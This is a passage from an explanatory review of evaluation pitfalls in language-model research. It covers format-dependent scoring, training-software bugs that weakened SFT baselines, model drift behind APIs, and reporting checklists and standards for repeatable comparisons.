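A low baseline doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes three competing explanations. The method's developers think a detail of the training algorithm strengthens the Qwen models' existing habit of working through problems in the style of computer code. Others point to contamination, since Qwen models can complete many MATH-500 problems from only part of the text. A third group thinks the gains depend on how strong the model already is. The studies used different prompts and settings, and the review calls the question open. Random rewards did little for Llama models or harmed them, and the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025.

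Wang and colleagues measured the model before and after training with Qwen's official evaluation software. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they accept that for some training problems the gain may come mainly from correcting the format of the model's answers, and that this correction also accounts for a large part of the gain from training on a full dataset. They maintain that certain problems teach the model more than formatting.

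Their central finding compares two trained models, so it doesn't depend on the starting score. Training on one problem and training on 1,209 problems both gave 73.6% on MATH-500. But if much of the training only corrected the answer format, it is less surprising that one problem was enough. They also found that training with no reward for correct answers, only a term that encourages varied output, raised the score by 27.4 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, re-examined several such claims and found that they hold mainly when the model is already good at the task.

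### Scoring the same answers twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) avoided mixed setups by scoring one set of stored answers with different programs. Training on mathematics usually teaches a model to put its final answer in a typeset box. Many scoring programs check only that box, so they miss correct answers that the untrained model gives in a plain sentence.

Lyu tested four publicly released pairs of models, each before and after RL, on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, subjects outside the RL training. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, but 4.0 with Lyu's own program, which accepts a stated answer wherever it appears. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. Language models that read the responses without being told which model wrote each one gave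 an estimate of 77%.

For one pair on 500 science questions, the result depended almost entirely on the program used to read the answers. The gain was 30.6 points with two programs that read only the box, 9.8 with Lyu's, and 1.0 with one that also accepts letters in the text. A program that looks for a line beginning "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points.

The 82% share is specific to these models and prompts. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, only 2.1% of the gain came from format, so nearly all of it was real. On MATH-500, where the untrained models already boxed nearly all their answers, the effect was close to zero for programs that read the box. Lyu also wrote the prompts and chose the scoring programs for each benchmark, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published score. But it shows that a scoring program can make one model appear much better than another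 when their answers are almost equally good. Unequal numbers of attempts, which Tu and colleagues describe, can do the same.

### Two bugs in the training software

Reasoning models are usually trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by RL that rewards the model's own correct answers. Several groups have proposed blending the two stages and reported that this beats the usual sequence. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the reported advantage to bugs that had weakened the SFT baseline.

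#### Lost gradients

When a training batch is too large for the GPU's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model's weights. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep this sum in main memory to save space on the GPU, but because of a bug it copied only the first micro-batch's gradient there. With four micro-batches, each update used only a quarter of the examples.

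Training still finished and produced a working model. The bug came from DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a September 2024 change meant to correct a different error in the same sum. Limozin fixed it in *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*. According to that fix's description, a commenter on the 2024 change had already pointed out the problem. Another change, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, fixed a related case in which the software silently lost every gradient except the last.

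#### An average of averages

The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training program that can run on top of DeepSpeed. SFT measures a model's error on each token of the worked solutions and should average over all the tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged within each small group of examples, then averaged the groups.

Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The correct average is 1.1, but averaging the two group averages gives 1.5, because each token in the short group counts nine times as much as one in the long group. Averaging the group averages works when all groups are the same length, which is normal in pretraining but rare in SFT.

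#### The corrected scores

Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT baseline on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed separately, and again in verl, an independently written program. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, reported with the standard deviation over three training seeds.

| SFT baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
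| Lost gradients fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The bugs lowered the score by 5.7 points, almost three times the lead in the invented row, and the SD of 0.8 did not reveal the error. Only the agreement with separately written software shows that 54.0 is about what the method should score.

One weak baseline in this family came from its training settings, not a bug. SRFT is a blended method whose developers had trained the SFT baseline with a tenth of the usual learning rate and twice the batch size. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 for SFT with those settings and 53.8 with the settings from the other papers. The change cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

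The usual sequence, a corrected SFT baseline followed by RL, averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT, the blended method with the best published average. On three tests of science and general knowledge, SRFT scored higher, at 62.5 to 59.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, the usual sequence led the best blended method by 22.2 points on mathematics, but that gap is harder to interpret because three of the five blended scores came from papers that had used a different prompt template.

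The headline comparison also involves unequal amounts of computation. The version that scored 57.0 had 500 steps of RL after SFT, and by Limozin and colleagues' formula it would need about twice as much computation to train as LUFFY, one of the blended methods. A version with only 50 steps of RL used about half as much as LUFFY and still averaged 55.6, so it is the better evidence.

The audit has the same weakness as the papers it criticises, because its authors re-ran the rival methods themselves. Their single run of LUFFY averaged 46.3 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with a published 50.1. Against the published scores, which are a fairer comparison, the corrected SFT baseline without any RL (52.2) beats LUFFY but not SRFT or HPT, another blended method. Limozin and colleagues also couldn't confirm the SFT setup behind HPT or a fourth method, ReLIFT. They accept that a blended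 stage might still help if it came after properly trained SFT. The groups behind these four methods and Prefix-RFT do not appear to have published a reply.

A baseline can also be too weak even when the software works correctly. One recent method trains a model to reason by rewarding it for predicting the next chunk of a text, and early papers compared it mainly with conventional SFT. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) instead compared it with SFT on a combined set of reasoning texts, and the SFT model was more accurate and took less compute to train.

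### Why the errors tend to favour the new method

The DeepSpeed bug could only hurt the SFT baselines, because the blended methods were built in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The baselines were trained with other software. Such a split is common, because people write new code for a new method and take the baseline from an existing program. Prefix-RFT then took its SFT scores from the LUFFY paper, so the same error affected a second comparison. When several papers report a gain over the same faulty baseline, they don't independently confirm the gain.

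Even when a new method and its baseline are equally likely to contain mistakes, researchers usually look harder for mistakes in the method. Suppose 100 groups each test a new method that is exactly as good as its baseline, and each method and each baseline has a 20% chance of containing a mistake that lowers its score by 5 points. If nobody found any mistakes, 16 groups would see their method win, 16 would see it lose and 68 would see a tie. But a group whose method loses or ties usually checks its own code. If every group fixed the mistakes in its method but left the baseline alone, 20 would see a 5-point win and 80 would see a tie. The 80 would probably not write a paper. Every published gain would then come from a faulty baseline, although only 20% of the baselines were faulty.

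Unequal tuning can produce a similar lead even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a method's score has an SD of 2 points across settings. By the same arithmetic as for reporting the best run, a group that tries 20 settings for its own method and three for an equally good baseline will on average see a lead of about 2 points, the same as in the invented row. The group may not remember trying 20, because much of the tuning happens while it is still developing the method.

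Dahl and colleagues give examples of seemingly neutral choices that can bias a comparison. Researchers may pick a schedule for lowering the learning rate that suits their new optimizer without knowing whether it suits the older one. They may also choose a task on which a model easily memorises its training data, then do too little to prevent this in a baseline that learns the training data faster. Dahl and colleagues add that the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results. A careful group may therefore spend more time on a comparison and report a smaller gain.

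AlgoPerf, a benchmark for optimizers, replaces comparisons that one side controls with a competition. Each group enters its own method and tunes it under shared rules and a limited budget, and its entry becomes a baseline for the others. The benchmark counts the tuning that a method needs as part of the method. The competition doesn't prevent bugs, but it means that the people who run each baseline want it to do well.

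## What must be published so that others can check the comparison?

Most new methods never enter a competition with shared rules, so other researchers can find a weak baseline only if the original team publishes enough for them to check it. Limozin and colleagues could trace the faults in the SFT baselines because anyone can read the training software's code. A commercial model that runs on its developer's servers is harder to check, because researchers who test it can't publish the model itself.

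### Models on someone else's servers

A company that offers a model over the internet can update the model or its servers at any time. Ortin (2026) points out in *SafeLLM4SE*, a reporting standard for studies of language models in software engineering, that such updates can alter results even when the model's name and settings stay the same.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented such a change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's March 2023 version told prime numbers from composite ones with 84% accuracy, but the June version got 51% on the same questions, about what guessing would give, partly because it less often worked through the steps when the prompt requested them. Programs that called the model "gpt-4" moved from the first version to the second without a code change. A drop of 33 points is hard to miss, but a 2-point change, as large as the lead in the invented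 row, could easily be mistaken for noise.

Some providers offer dated model versions, which are safer to cite than a general name. But a provider can still withdraw a dated version, after which nobody outside the company can run it.

Users also have limited control over settings. A provider may offer no seed, accept only the default temperature, or accept a seed without promising identical answers. Ortin therefore recommends reporting the seed where one exists, but not assuming that it makes a run repeatable. NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that companies serving the same open model may limit text length differently or store the weights less precisely, which can materially change what the model can do.

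### What others can still check

If the model's answers are published, other people can grade them again with a different harness, as Lyu did, and recalculate every score and paired difference. This requires no new answers, so it works even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

While the model is still available, a second group can rerun it and test whether the new scores fit the old distribution. The three printed scores of the invented prompted model give a 95% prediction interval of 64.9 to 80.8 for one more run, so a model that had become 7 points worse would usually pass. The answers to individual questions allow a much stricter test, because they show how many questions the model got right in some runs and wrong in others. If the SD estimated from that count is also 1.6 points, and the answers to different questions vary independently between runs, the interval narrows to between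 69.2 and 76.5.

The same file can reveal a change in the model that does not affect the average score. With an SD of 1.6 points, or eight questions, two runs of an unchanged model should disagree on about 128 of the 500 questions. If a run a year later disagrees with the earlier runs on 200, the model has probably changed, even if it still scores 73%.

Open weights remove the dependence on a provider. Ortin's worked example compares a Gemini model, accessed through Google's service, with a small Qwen model that Ortin ran with the program Ollama. The report gives the Qwen model's name and the Ollama version, so a reader can set up nearly the same system again. For Gemini, it lists the online service as available on 24 September 2026, which nobody can restore.

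Open weights don't guarantee that others will get the same score, since results still vary with the hardware and serving software. NAAIMES considers degraded serving a particular risk for evaluators who host a model themselves, because they may use compressed weights, buggy software or the wrong prompt template. It recommends running a few questions first, comparing the results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

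Authors who need a commercial model can add an open one as a reference point. If a later group reproduces the open model's score but not the commercial model's, the harness is unlikely to be the cause of the difference, and the commercial model has probably changed.

### How common good reporting is

The most widely quoted count comes from Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They classified text-generation papers posted online between 2022 and 2024. The share that used statistical inference, such as a significance test or a confidence interval, fell from 32.6% to 28.0%. The share without any statistical validation rose from 57.3% to 61.5%, and about a tenth of the papers were in neither group.

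Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues cite these figures as a decline across papers that evaluate language models, but the count covers only text generation. It also doesn't measure how many papers report a spread. A paper that reports only a mean ± SD describes its scores without drawing an inference from them, so it may well be counted as having no validation.

The low share of papers that report a test or an interval is more informative than its fall of 4.6 points between the two years. Even in the year with the higher share, two papers in three reported neither. If the papers are a sample of the field's work, the fall is statistically significant only with about 770 papers or more in each year.

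More recent sources describe the same problem but give no new counts. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines a well-known test of mathematical reasoning, calls the absence of significance tests a persistent concern. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, argues that the statistical tools already exist but researchers have adopted them unevenly.

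Practice differs between fields and organisations. About one in five of the graph-learning papers Ritzert collected reported no standard deviations. Epoch AI, which evaluates commercial models, often ran each model 8 to 16 times in 2025, according to Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues. Arawjo compared model developers' charts and found that developers were less consistent about error bars.

### What the guidance asks for

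#### Checklists for authors

NeurIPS authors have to answer whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines reprinted in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), they should state what varied, whether the bars show the SD or the SE, how they calculated the bars and what assumptions they made. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as an error rate below zero. The guidelines for this question don't mention the number of runs, the paired difference or the source of the baseline's score.

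Authors can also answer that they did none of this. *Recurrent Residual Quantization* (2026), a paper about compressing language models, states in its checklist that its results come from single runs without error bars or tests. This disclosure is useful to readers, but a test might have been possible without more runs, because the question-by-question test of Kübler and colleagues needs only one run of each version.

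Some evidence suggests that conference checklists help. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024) assessed more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024 on criteria such as statistical tests and reproducibility, and noted that they were effective against some of the problems it found.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist, with 32 items in eight groups. It is designed for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, for example about how predictable people's lives are. Papers that mainly propose a better method fall outside its scope, so it wouldn't formally cover the invented comparison. Its reproducibility items are still relevant. They call for links to the exact dataset and the exact version of the code, a description of the computers, written instructions, and a script that produces all the results.

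Those items depend on a reader being able to run the model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that proprietary models can change without adequate notice and that the resulting problems may be hard to resolve. They leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful in such cases.

Ortin's standard, written for language models, requires the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and time of the runs, the prompts, the temperature, the number of runs, the stopping rule, a measure of spread and a confidence interval. For a comparison, it also requires the difference with its own confidence interval, a statistical test and an effect size. It has no entry for how a baseline was obtained or tuned.

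#### Official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NAAIMES still cited the initial draft when it published its own guidance in July. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to add the reliability of AI agents to the document.

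A second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is a finished report from February 2026. It recommends that evaluators choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions, and state whether they are estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy. Psychologists have known about the mistake of confusing the two since Clark described it in 1973 for experiments that use a fixed list of words.

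A test of 22 language models on three benchmarks showed that a mean can hide large differences in consistency. A group of the models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results on individual questions were steadier for problems about simple tables than for problems about whether an argument is valid. Readers can see such a difference only if a paper includes repeated results for each question.

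NAAIMES gives the most detailed advice on records. Evaluators should keep the full inputs and outputs, including those of any language-model judge, and label each run as debugging, development or final test. Readers could then tell whether a paper's three runs were the only three. Evaluators should also record the provider, the settings and the commit, which identifies the exact version of the code.

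The guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, which doesn't suit a small benchmark. With 500 questions, that split would leave 100 to 150 for the score and raise its SE from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.5. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions is usually what matters, so authors could tune on 100 questions and keep 400 for the final score.

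### A template for the invented paper

The template below combines these requirements with the baseline details discussed earlier. The entries are as invented as the example itself.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test questions | 500, the same for both systems, none dropped |
| Runs of the prompted model | three: 71.2, 73.0, 74.4 |
| Training seeds of the baseline | 1, 2 and 3, one run each: 70.2, 70.8, 71.4 |
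| What varied | prompted model: the random draw of tokens; baseline: the starting values of new weights and the order of the training examples |
| Number after ± | sample SD: 72.9 ± 1.6 and 70.8 ± 0.6 |
| Paired difference | 2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 5.1 that covers questions, runs and seeds |
| Model, provider and dates | version dated 15 August 2026, from the developer's own service, on 14, 15 and 21 September 2026 |
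| Settings | temperature 0.7; no seed available; limit of 4,096 tokens, reached by 3 of 1,500 answers |
| Prompt | full text in the appendix; best of 12 wordings on 100 separate validation questions |
| Harness | name, version and commit; 9 of 1,500 answers unreadable and counted as wrong |
| Baseline's source | re-implemented from the original paper; commit of the new code; 4,000 labelled training examples |
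| Baseline's tuning | best of 12 settings on the same 100 validation questions |
| Baseline's scores | published 72.4, obtained 70.8, cause of the gap unknown |
| Question-level outputs | a file of 3,000 rows, each with the question's number, the system, the run or seed, the full answer and the mark |

The completed form hardly supports a claim of a clear win, because the interval for the lead includes zero and the lead over the baseline's published score is only 0.5 points. At most, the results show that the prompted model scored slightly higher in an experiment too small to show whether it is better.

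The run dates matter because the provider may have updated the model between runs. The prompted model's scores rise with each run, and the third run took place six days after the second. Three scores from an unchanged model come out in rising order one time in six, so the rise is weak evidence of an update. But if the provider announced an update on 18 September, a reader who had the dates would know to treat the third run separately.

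The file of answers is the most useful entry for checking the others. A reader can use it to recalculate both means, both SDs and the paired interval, and to see whether the harness misread any answers. Publishing it risks contaminating later models, so researchers with a private benchmark can instead publish only the question numbers and marks. Others can then still make a paired comparison, but they can't check the marking.

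### The cost for small groups

Most of the template only needs writing down, since authors already know the model's name, the dates, the prompt and what their ± means. Evaluation often produces the question-level results anyway. For example, the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open program, provides a score for each question, and Kübler and colleagues built their test on top of it.

The cost of extra runs depends on the task. At 5 cents an answer, one run over 500 questions costs $25, and ten runs cost $250. Agents can cost far more. Three runs of everything would have cost Hu and colleagues $7,500. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues doubt that smaller teams can afford 8 to 16 runs and recommend two as a default. But an interval calculated from two total scores is nearly useless, because its multiplier is 12.7, compared with 4.3 for three runs. A group that can afford only two runs should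 estimate the spread from the individual questions.

Ortin proposes that researchers start with a minimum number of runs and continue until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. In the worked example, each model was run on the 164 HumanEval problems at least 30 times, and the interval's total width could be at most 1 point. Runs of the Gemini model, which had an SD of 1.1 points, stopped at the minimum of 30, while the Qwen model, with an SD of 2.0 points, needed 67.

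This rule is safer than adding runs until one system wins, because a narrow interval doesn't favour either system. It can still stop too early when the scores happen to be close together, so Ortin advises reporting the stopping rule. The larger problem is that the interval covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. The prompted model in the invented row would need about 40 runs, costing about $1,000, to meet the 1-point target. Those runs would lower the SE of its lead over the baseline only from 1.6 to about 1.3 points, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

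Some groups can save money by leaving out questions on which the two systems are unlikely to disagree. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half of MMLU-Pro and kept most of the questions on which a compressed model and its original disagreed. Accuracy on the remaining questions no longer means much by itself. The saving would be smaller for a prompted model and a fine-tuned baseline, which disagree more often than two versions of one model do.

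The designers of reporting standards know that they are adding work. Kapoor and colleagues removed overly specific items to save authors time, and they defend the remaining 32 on the grounds that the same errors keep recurring across fields. Recht's complaint that nobody has shown such rules to improve papers applies here too. NAAIMES doesn't specify what evaluators with few resources should put first. Entries that take only writing time are an easy first choice, and the file of answers should come next, since others can use it to run analyses that the evaluators lacked the resources for.

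Rebuilding and tuning the baseline is likely to be the most expensive step for a small group. A group that can't afford it usually has to copy the published score and give up the paired comparison. If the baseline's answers to the 500 questions had been published, the invented paper could have included a paired comparison with the baseline's 72.4 without training anything.
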